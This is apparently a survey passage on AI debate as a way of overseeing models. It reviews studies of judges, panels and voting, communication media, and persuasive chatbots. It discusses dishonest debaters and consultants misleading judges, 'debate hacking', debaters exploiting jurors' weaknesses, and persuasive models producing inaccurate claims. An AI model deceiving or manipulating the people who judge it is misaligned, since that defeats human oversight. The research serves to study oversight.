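Joint resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points overall, but debate did unusually badly in this comparison. One of the two models was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Always taking the better model's answer would have scored higher than joint resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, showing the judge two separate consultancies also worked better.

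The judge contributed very little to joint resolution. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. If the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never rejected it. Joint resolution also lost its advantage when the judge was more capable, with debate beating it by 2.8 to 3.7 points in tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

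Jiang and colleagues assume that both models reason honestly, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could exploit joint resolution as well as debate. They did not train any models with the protocol. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2026) analyzes the incentives in consensus-seeking and competitive debates and concludes that both are open to "debate hacking".

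## Judges who question, deliberate or vote

In most experiments so far, a single judge reads the speeches and gives a verdict. In some protocols, the judge can also question the debaters between rounds, or several judges discuss the debate or vote on it.

### Questions between rounds

A question from the judge could help more than another speech, because the judge knows best what is still unclear. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a character in a story stole a ring. If neither mentions where the ring was that morning, the judge can ask both to quote the relevant passage.

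Khan and colleagues tested letting the judge write a question or comment, which both debaters saw, between rounds of their debates about hidden stories. Human judges were equally accurate with and without this option, but model judges became less accurate when GPT-4 Turbo put questions to the debaters. In a preliminary test with a Qwen model, Elasky and colleagues found that questions had no significant effect on accuracy, so they left them out of their main experiments.

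One likely reason is that each debater already has an opponent who raises the awkward points. In consultancy the judge has to raise them. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies that misled people, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues saw the same failure. Questions did seem to help model judges in consultancy. Their accuracy rose with the number of rounds, perhaps because questioning made them less ready to agree with the consultant.

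According to Arnesen and colleagues, Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why debate helped judges in their study but not in that of Parrish and colleagues: the debates were longer, the judge could not read the story, and the judge could ask questions. Because all three changed at once, comparing the two studies cannot show which of them mattered, but the later tests make the questions the least likely cause.

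*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an older experiment in which people questioned a chatbot before answering. On factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange were significantly less likely to be right. People probably ask more when a question is hard, so this doesn't show that the extra questions misled them. In a new experiment, 192 people could question a version of GPT-4 that they knew was right most of the time. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those arguments made no difference overall but improved accuracy when the model's own answer was wrong. Everyone could ask questions, so this improvement came from seeing the opposing case.

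*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes two difficulties for any judge who asks questions. The model's answers can steer the judge towards certain follow-up questions, so a guarantee has to hold after every possible conversation. The judge may also carry out a check wrongly. For example, a check might let through 20% of false claims when done correctly. If the judge does 10% of checks wrongly and accepts the claim each time, the judge accepts 28% of false claims overall.

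### People with recorded beliefs

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest of these studies on the judge's role, with 507 people and eight language models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, on American policy toward supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea was not viable.

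Each judge first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their answers split them into two roughly equal groups, one with true general beliefs and one with false ones. They then chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which gave simultaneous speeches of at most 100 words in each of three rounds, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, judges questioned a single copy of the model instead.

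Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges. Until the discussion, they did the same as the main debate group, so the experiment contains three tests of debate. The p-values in the table account for the number of tests the researchers ran.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
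| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, later discussed with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

In the main debate group, 23 people changed their answer, 19 of them from wrong to right. This suggests that debate did more than make people switch at random. Random switching would also have raised accuracy, because more people had started wrong than right, but on average only about 13.5 of the 23 changes would have been from wrong to right.

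The size of the benefit is less certain. The main group had the lowest starting accuracy and the largest gain, 16 points. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points. The evidence that debate beats consultancy also depends on how much people improved. The difference in final accuracy, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, could be due to chance in samples of this size.

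Consultancy had a clearer effect on confidence, raising the average from 57 to 73 although accuracy did not improve. After debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68. Confidence was still a useful signal after a debate, since 74% of judgments with a confidence of at least 75 were right.

People with a false general belief gained most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though most of them still chose the wrong statement afterwards. Accuracy among people with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant by itself, as each group had fewer than 50 people.

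Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same topic after the debate, to see whether they had learned something more general. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before, but it was not significantly above chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because this result was within a point of the main group's. However, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups ran from −15 to +13 points, so the data are consistent with a much smaller benefit on related questions.

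### Human panels

The 127 people in the first discussion group met in online chat rooms after reading the debate. Each room had two to four judges and a coordinator, who encouraged everyone to take part and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In the second discussion group, each person talked with two language models that argued for opposite statements. The researchers did not tell people what they were talking to. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

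Simulated voting gave higher figures. Carro and colleagues used answers they had already collected to form 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate. They counted votes in two ways. In a majority vote, every judge counts equally. In a weighted vote, each judge counts in proportion to their confidence, so one judge with a confidence of 95 outvotes two with 40 and 45.

| Rule | Panels right before the debate | Panels right after it | Adjusted p |
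|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

These p-values compare the panels' answers before and after the debate, so they do not show that weighted voting is better than majority voting, or that either is better than a single judge. After the debate, the weighted vote was correct for 47 panels and the majority vote for 45.

Simple arithmetic explains most of what voting added. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

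P = 3p² − 2p³

About 59% of the individual judges in the three debate groups were right after reading, so the majority-vote formula predicts that a panel would be right 63% of the time. The observed figure was 62.5%. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are more often wrong than right. For example, if each judge is right 45% of the time, a panel of three is right only 43% of the time. Voting therefore helps only if the debate first brings individual judges above 50%.

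Khan and colleagues found a larger benefit from pooling the judgments of better-informed judges. Their human judges were right 88% of the time individually, and pooling up to six judgments, weighted by confidence, raised this to between 95% and 98%. Different judges could see different debates on the same question, so the researchers could not tell whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or made up for weak speeches by the honest debater.

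### Model judges

The models judged debates on the same statements. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
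| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model also tested with consultancy, and its accuracy fell there too, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

Speech order explains much of the loss among the small models. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side appeared first and 42.4% when it appeared second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. In a separate comparison, the order made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

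The models started with much more knowledge than the people did, so the researchers made the comparison fairer by telling half of the model judges to hold the true general belief and half the false one. This lowered the larger models' initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%), but not that of the other three models.

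These averages combine changes in opposite directions. Among GPT-5.2 judges, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% for those assigned the true belief and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for those assigned the false belief, so debate mostly reinforced the assigned view. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the accuracy of judges assigned the false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three or seven model judges, in which either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. Uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In mixed panels, the judges were drawn from five models and each had a demographic persona. Each judge gave a verdict on the debate, exchanged arguments with the others, and then gave a second verdict.

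Discussion raised the accuracy of judges in seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In uniform panels of the same size, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Uniform panels of three did worst when they had to reach a consensus, falling from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). However, the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree. This happened in 4.1% of cases and could explain much of that fall.

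Judges tended to give in to the majority. In uniform panels of three that did not have to reach consensus, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. The next table compares minority judges who held the true belief with those who held the false one.

| Panel | True-belief minority judges who gave up the right answer | False-belief minority judges who adopted it |
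|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Mixed, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Mixed, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though they were more confident on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The evidence for that is thin, because the difference within uniform panels of three was not significant once the researchers adjusted for confidence and the number of tests (p = 0.22). The clearest result is that mixed panels of seven behaved differently from uniform ones (p < 0.001). The researchers also note that the judges with the false belief may simply have followed their instructions more firmly, in which case the result would reflect prompting rather than persuasion.

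The reason mixed panels did better is also unclear, since they differed in both models and personas. Before reading anything, 61.3% of the judges in mixed panels of seven already chose the right statement, compared with 50.5% in uniform panels. Instructions to hold a false belief also affected mixed panels the least. Some judges may have kept using what they really knew, and discussion may have spread it to the others.

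When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted as judges, debate brought no significant gain, whether there were three judges or seven. Khan and colleagues had more success by running one GPT-4 Turbo judge several times on the same debate. The majority verdict from three runs was 4 points more accurate than a single verdict, but further runs didn't improve accuracy. In consultancy, the same method lowered accuracy slightly.

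Juries are one proposed defence against judge hacking, but this study does not test them against a debater that looks for weaknesses. The debaters argued for statements the researchers had chosen. A trained debater could look for claims that most jurors get wrong.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was about whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for the claim and another argued against it, both using reference sources. Debates lasted three rounds, and the judge could question either copy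 after each round. The table shows judge accuracy before and after debate and consultancy, with 448 sessions of each.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. They emphasise that it helped mainstream judges most, but its lead over consultancy was larger for them (15.2 points, p below 0.01) than for sceptics (4.7 points, p = 0.2) because consultancy misled them more. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue against it, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Perhaps mainstream judges were more willing to trust an apparent expert. In a model that allowed for each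 person's repeated judgments, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13).

The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so a sceptical outlook hardly affected how well people judged these claims. That makes the study a weaker test of whether debate corrects false beliefs than Carro and colleagues' study, where the two belief groups' initial accuracy differed by more than 40 points. However, this study's judges cared about the subject, whereas few people have firm opinions about supercomputers. Both studies found that people improved with debate but not, overall, with consultancy.

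Model judges were about as accurate as people in this study. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, a small Qwen model 70.7% and people 70.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3% when the researchers gave it the human judges' demographic details and COVID-19 views, and to 78.5% when the debaters also had this information.

GPT-4o without a persona was about as accurate as the human judges but agreed with the human judge on only 67.9% of debates, so the people and the model were often wrong about different claims. Two judges with their accuracy would agree 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated. Giving the model a matching persona did not increase agreement in debates. Developers who want a model to stand in for human judges would therefore have to check more than its average accuracy.

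### Why people and models might respond differently

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Most people reading about an obscure technology learn something from both sides. Model judges had probably read about it in training, so they had less to gain. The large gains that Khan and colleagues found for model judges support this explanation, because those judges could not know the hidden stories.

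As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and from a wrong answer to the right one in under 3%. Prior knowledge explains why a judge would gain little from debate, but not why it would get worse. A judge that knew the answer and relied on that knowledge would have ignored the false side.

The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when no text was hidden, debate helped mid-strength judges most. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, while the small open models were too weak to follow the arguments. GPT-5.2 does not fit this account well, because it gained the most even though it is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and so was presumably closer to the debaters. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation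 tentative and did not vary the gap directly. They also did not report how often the debater model could pick the true statement itself, which would have measured more directly what it could teach each judge.

Another reason Kenton and colleagues offer is that developers mostly train models to answer questions, so weighing two opposing cases is a less familiar task. The small models' strong preference for whichever side came first is consistent with this explanation.

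Trying to give models false beliefs may have made the comparison with people worse. The prompt told each model to answer sincerely from an assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave good enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might treat these as conflicting instructions. A person who has never heard of Concorde can learn about it from a debate, but a model in the same condition has to choose whether to keep its assigned point of view.

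The debates may also have been unusually easy for people. The researchers required the dishonest debater to stay consistent with the false general belief, so it had to argue, for example, that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A reader who vaguely remembered Concorde could reject that at once. A debater free to choose its own lie would pick something more plausible. This can't be the whole explanation, because dishonest consultants had to follow the same rule and people did not improve with consultancy.

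Testing both kinds of judge on discoveries made after the models' training would help separate these explanations. If the models then improved as much as people did, their prior knowledge would be the main reason for the gap. If they still did not improve, the more likely cause would be how they weigh arguments.

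## Human groups and audiences over text, voice and live meetings

In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who discussed a debate in an online chat room became more confident but no more accurate. Psychologists have for decades compared chat with formats such as face-to-face meetings, telephone calls, video calls and delayed messages. They have also tested whether people are easier to persuade in writing, by voice or on video. Most of these experiments differ from AI debate because group members usually want the same result, so nobody has a reason to lie, and audiences usually hear only one side.

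### Hidden profiles

A hidden profile is a group task in which the best option looks worse to every member until they combine what they know. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla must choose a site for a clinic, and the right choice is the site with more advantages.

| Site | Anna knows | Ben knows | Carla knows | All facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | Parking, bus stop | Parking, bus stop | Parking, bus stop | 2 advantages |
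| East | Low rent | Large rooms | Step-free entrance | 3 advantages |

Each of them sees two advantages for West and one for East, so a vote would be unanimous and wrong. Adding up their totals would also fail, because they would count the parking and the bus stop three times each and get six for West and three for East. To find the right answer, they have to name the individual advantages and count each one once.

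Groups often fail at this because they spend most of their time on facts that everyone already knows, which psychologists call the common knowledge effect. One explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. If each person has a 50% chance of mentioning each fact they know, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of the three will mention the parking (1 − 0.5³), but only a 12.5% chance that all three of East's advantages will come up (0.5³).

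### Face to face, by telephone and by chat

Graetz, Kimble and colleagues (1997), in *Information Sharing in Face-to-Face, Teleconferencing, and Electronic Chat Groups*, ran a hidden-profile experiment for the US Air Force. The 148 participants, mostly students, worked in groups of four to rank three companies' proposals for a surveillance aircraft by how many of ten criteria each met. Every member had a different checklist, but each checklist showed Franklin's proposal meeting five criteria, Cape's four and Starlight's two. The combined checklists reversed this order, with Starlight meeting eight, Cape six and Franklin five.

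The researchers randomly assigned each group to talk in one room, hold a telephone conference or type in a chat program. Groups had 15 minutes to decide. Members could look at their own checklists throughout, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that other members might have information their own checklists lacked.

| | Face to face | Telephone | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 | 14 | 11 |
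| Groups with the correct ranking | 92% | 100% | 45% |
| Average time to decide | 6.1 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Share of statements spent checking facts | 30% | 32% | 19% |

Chat groups were significantly less accurate than telephone and face-to-face groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Talking instead of typing therefore made a large difference on this task, while being able to see each other added little.

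Four of the six chat groups that failed used the right method, going through the criteria one by one, but could not keep the information in order. Some tried to type out a table, but the program did not let anyone edit text already on the screen. The other two chat groups, and the only face-to-face group that failed, added up each member's totals, the same mistake as in the clinic example.

The result is partly due to the software of the time, which showed each person's messages in a separate window. Graetz and colleagues thought a shared spreadsheet would have helped. The time limit may also have hurt the chat groups, since on average they used almost all of it. Afterwards, all 148 participants said they agreed with their group's decision, including those whose group was wrong, so agreement within a group did not indicate whether it had the right answer.

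### In person and on Zoom

Video calls let people hear and see each other, unlike text chat, but they may not match a meeting in person. Javalagi, Harris-Watson and DeChurch (2023), in *Zooming in and Zoning out*, gave a hidden-profile task to 175 student teams over four years. Each team had 30 minutes to decide which of three planets would best support a human colony. Teams met in person before the COVID-19 pandemic, on Zoom while universities taught remotely, and in person with face masks after classrooms reopened.

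| Meeting | Teams | Teams with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| In person with masks | 19 | 3 (16%) |
| Zoom | 96 | 8 (8%) |

The difference between Zoom and unmasked meetings was statistically significant, but the masked teams did not differ significantly from either.

A team that picked a planet at random would have been right a third of the time. The teams that met in person did no better than that, and the Zoom teams did much worse, presumably because the facts that everyone shared pointed to the wrong planet.

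The date of the course determined how a team met, so teams were not assigned at random. The first year of the pandemic could also have affected the Zoom students' concentration or motivation. Javalagi and colleagues suggest that video calls may be tiring and make it easier to do other things during a meeting. But they did not measure how much information the teams shared, so they cannot show where the Zoom teams went wrong.

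Other studies do not show a steady improvement from text to voice to video. *The Effects Of Synchronous Collaborative Technologies On Decision Making* (Baker, 2002) compared 64 teams whose members worked in different places. Teams that typed decided as well as teams that talked, but adding video to audio significantly improved decisions.

Handgraaf, Milch and colleagues (2012), in *Web-conferencing as a viable method for group decision research*, found that groups talking by voice conference made much the same choices as groups meeting in person. The groups chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease outbreak. This question has no right answer, so the result is about preferences and can't show whether the medium affects accuracy.

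### Delayed messages

In a delayed discussion, people have time to think and look things up, but they may wait hours for a reply. In *A comparative content analysis of face-to-face vs. asynchronous group decision making* (Benbunan-Fich, Hiltz and Turoff, 2002), groups worked on a case study either face to face or through a computer conference with delayed replies. The delayed groups had broader discussions and wrote more complete reports, but groups in both formats left about 15% of the issues they had discussed out of their reports.

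A comparison of five-person groups of professional workers solving a general-knowledge problem found the opposite. Groups using delayed conferencing shared less information than face-to-face groups, considered fewer aspects of the task and solved it less effectively. The difference between the tasks might explain the conflicting results. A case report improves with every relevant issue that someone adds, whereas a problem with one solution requires the group to combine its members' information.

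How a group first meets may matter less. *Does medium matter?* (2011) describes an experiment in which 136 people from 14 countries worked in teams for two weeks through delayed text messages. The teams first met briefly in person, by audio, by video or in text, and the researchers found no significant differences between these conditions.

### Reviews of many experiments

Baltes, Dickson and colleagues (2002) concluded in their meta-analysis, *Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making*, that groups communicating by computer made less effective decisions than face-to-face groups. Most of the computer groups used text, such as chat or email. According to Handgraaf and colleagues, the difference was significant for tasks with a correct answer and for tasks where members had partly conflicting interests, but not for decisions without a correct answer. The finding on tasks with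 a correct answer is the most relevant here because AI debate is meant for questions of that kind.

Bordia (1997), in *Face-to-face versus computer-mediated communication*, reviewed 18 experiments and found that discussions by computer took longer than face-to-face ones and that participants understood them less well. But people contributed more equally, produced more ideas and felt less pressure to conform. The evidence on the quality of their work was inconclusive.

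Group support systems do more than carry messages, for example by organising ideas or collecting votes. Fjermestad (2003), *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research*, reviewed comparisons of these systems with face-to-face meetings. The most common result was no difference, and 29.2% of results across all tasks and media favoured the systems. On decision tasks, the figure was 46.4% for groups that communicated with a delay.

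In *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams*, Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues (2011) combined 94 studies of 5,596 groups to try to explain why reviews disagreed. They distinguished unique sharing, which is passing on facts that other members lack, from open sharing, which is how freely a team exchanges information in general, including facts that everyone knows. Teams that relied more on technology shared more unique information but were less open.

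Performance was more strongly related to sharing unique information in face-to-face teams and to openness in virtual teams. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who rarely see each other need ordinary conversation to build trust. Light use of technology was associated with better information sharing, and heavy use with worse. These results are averages over studies with different tasks and tools, so they don't show that a particular team would do better if it changed its medium.

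### Media richness and media synchronicity

Media richness theory, from the 1980s, ranks media by how much they convey beyond the literal words, such as tone of voice and facial expression. Face-to-face conversation is the richest medium, and plain text is among the poorest. Richness differs from bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry. A long document can contain more facts than a short conversation but reveal much less about the writer's mood.

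In the Air Force experiment, face-to-face groups did not make better decisions than telephone groups, so richer media do not always lead to better decisions. Delayed text also did well in one study and badly in another, which a ranking of media cannot explain.

Media synchronicity theory looks instead at what a group is trying to do. It separates two processes:

- Conveyance is passing on information that others lack and giving them time to absorb it.
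- Convergence is reaching a shared understanding of what the information means.

The theory predicts that delayed media suit conveyance, because people can write messages carefully and reread those they receive. Live media suit convergence, because people can check right away that they understand each other. In the clinic example, the three members could first send each other their lists and then talk to settle whether Anna's "parking" and Ben's "parking" are the same advantage. Most tasks require both processes, so the best medium may change partway through.

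The chat groups in the Air Force experiment seem to have failed at convergence. Most of them exchanged individual criteria, but they checked facts with each other less often and could not combine the lists. However, the theory also gives reason to expect text to help with a task that is mostly exchanging lists. A researcher could have used the theory to explain either result afterwards, so the experiment only weakly supports it.

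The broader discussions among delayed groups fit the prediction about conveyance, but the study in which delayed groups shared less contradicts it. The theory also implies that Zoom, which has live sound and video, should work almost as well as meeting in person, but Zoom teams solved the planet problem far less often. The pandemic could account for some of that difference.

*Differences are Different* reports a direct test with 46 teams. Compared with talking face to face, text communication improved both the sharing and the integration of knowledge in racially diverse teams, but impaired both in mixed-gender teams. The theory alone would predict that text helps sharing and hurts integration. Who is in the group may therefore matter as much as whether it is sharing or integrating knowledge. The distinction between conveyance and convergence helps describe what went wrong in a group, but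 these results do not show that it reliably predicts which medium will work best.

### Persuasion in writing, audio and video

A person judging a debate has less to coordinate than a member of a group. The judge mainly has to understand the arguments and decide which ones to believe. Psychologists who study persuasion separate these steps in much the same way:

P(persuaded) = P(understands) × P(accepts, having understood)

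Suppose 90% of readers understand a difficult argument and half of those who do accept it, so it persuades 45%. On video, perhaps only 60% of viewers understand it but 65% of those accept it, so it persuades 39%. If the argument were easy enough for 90% of viewers to understand, it would persuade about 59% of them.

Chaiken (1975) tested this idea with about 250 people in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*. They read, heard or watched a law student argue that a company should not have to compensate workers for a lost Christmas bonus. One version used short sentences and common words, and the other made the same points in longer sentences with rarer words. The table shows how much further, on a 15-point scale, people moved towards the student's position than a control group did.

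| Message | Written | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Difficult | 4.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The easy message was most persuasive on video, and the difficult one was most persuasive in writing. People understood the easy message about equally well in all three media, but understood the difficult one better in writing. Across both versions, readers remembered an average of 2.4 of the student's arguments, compared with 2.0 for listeners and 1.9 for viewers. Chaiken found little direct evidence for the other half of the theory, that people accept a message more readily when they can see and hear the speaker.

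Difficult speech was less persuasive partly because people understood less of it and partly because they found it less pleasant to listen to. Pleasantness predicted opinion change slightly better than memory did.

Chaiken also had an actor deliver the spoken versions in either a confident or a hesitant manner. People noticed the difference, but it did not significantly change their opinions. This is mildly reassuring, although the study used only one actor and one topic.

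Chaiken and Eagly published the same pattern in 1976, apparently from this experiment. In a 1983 study, they varied the speaker's likeability. Stiff and Mongeau (2016) explain in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* that a likeable speaker was more persuasive on video than in audio or writing, while an unlikeable one was less persuasive on video. Video draws attention to the speaker, which helps or hurts depending on what people think of that person, regardless of whether the argument is sound.

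In other experiments, video was not the best medium for remembering or understanding a message. In *Modality of Communication and Recall of Health-Related Information*, Corston and Colman (1997) gave 108 students the same health warning in different media, and those who read or heard it remembered more than those who watched it. In *The Effect of Presentation Media on Recipient Performance in Text-based Information Systems*, Kasper and Morris found in a small experiment that people understood messages better by reading than by listening.

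These results support the usual practice of giving human judges a written transcript, especially for difficult questions. A judge can reread a step in an argument and compare it with the reply. But writing also makes a difficult false argument easier to follow. Chaiken measured only how far people moved towards the speaker's position, and better understanding made them move further. Whether better understanding also improves verdicts depends on whether the judge can find the flaw in a false argument or an opponent points it out.

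### Detecting lies and fabricated speeches

Voice and video might also help a judge detect lies. A 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. They were better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see, so the voice seems more useful than the face.

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested a related skill, telling real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump from fabricated ones. A voice actor voiced the fabricated speeches in the first experiment, and a speech synthesiser did in a later one. Software altered the speakers' lips to match. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

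| What people received | Accuracy, voice actor | Accuracy, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People relied more on how a speech sounded and looked than on its content. The two columns differ in more than the voice, because in the first experiment people also knew that half the speeches were fake and learned after each answer whether they were right. Another experiment used both kinds of voice under the same conditions. On video, people recognised 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic one. Better synthesis therefore removes some of the advantage of a richer channel.

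More information can also make a fake more believable. In one experiment, all the video was genuine, but an actor had replaced the speaker's voice in half the recordings. People identified the actor's voice as fake about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only about 75% of the time when they also saw the video. The video made them more inclined to believe any voice, so they also recognised the real speaker more often, and their overall accuracy stayed at about 80%.

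In the final experiment, Groh and colleagues asked people what came to mind, without mentioning authenticity. People expressed suspicion about only 32% of the fake videos, 13% of the fake audio clips and 7% of the fake transcripts, compared with 6%, 9% and 5% of the real ones.

None of this applies directly to AI debate. The participants had to decide whether a politician had really given a speech, not whether its claims were true, and a genuine speech can contain false claims. The cues were also specific to a familiar person's voice and face, or were faults in the software. A model doesn't give itself away by getting nervous, and its developers can choose its tone of voice. A judge could therefore probably learn little about a model's honesty from a synthetic voice, which might also make the model more likeable.

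Cues such as how long a debater takes to write matter more when the debaters are people. If Michael and colleagues had not hidden writing times from the judges, the judges might have been right more often, but the experiment would then have made debate with models look more effective than it is.

### Conversation with a persuasive model

People who talk to a model can ask questions and raise objections, which they can't do with a written text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much this adds to persuasion. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a percentage scale before and after the conversation.

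Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) further than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

People in conversation also received more material, and that material, rather than the exchange itself, may have persuaded them. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, while a 200-word message takes about a minute to read. Comparing a conversation with a written case of the same length and content would separate the two effects.

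The amount of factual material seems to matter. The researchers told the models to use different persuasion strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

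However, the models and instructions that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A language model with web search rated the claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a form of best-of-N sampling. A separate model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. With openly available models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for falsehoods.

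Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims persuaded no better than accurate ones once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Models may make more mistakes when they try to produce many facts quickly. Training on successful conversations made the open models more accurate, though no more persuasive, so persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict.

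### What changes when there is an opponent

A persuasive model with nobody to contradict it resembles a consultant in the debate experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues' results therefore help explain why people often become more confident after consultancy without becoming more accurate. The results are less informative about debate, where an opponent could challenge the inaccurate claims. The questions were also matters of political opinion, so the shifts in attitude cannot be used to judge whether people moved towards or away from a right answer.

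A large number of claims could be a problem even with an opponent. Under the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. An opponent with 150 words for a rebuttal would have about 23 words for each inaccurate claim, which is hardly enough to explain what is wrong with it. But a word limit on both sides would also reduce the number of claims.

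Debaters who have both read the whole source are less likely to fail the way hidden-profile groups do. A debater who argues for the East site and knows all three of its advantages has a strong incentive to mention them. An opponent would look for the facts that a cooperative group forgets to discuss. This benefit of debate disappears if each debater knows only part of the material, or if neither has noticed a decisive fact.

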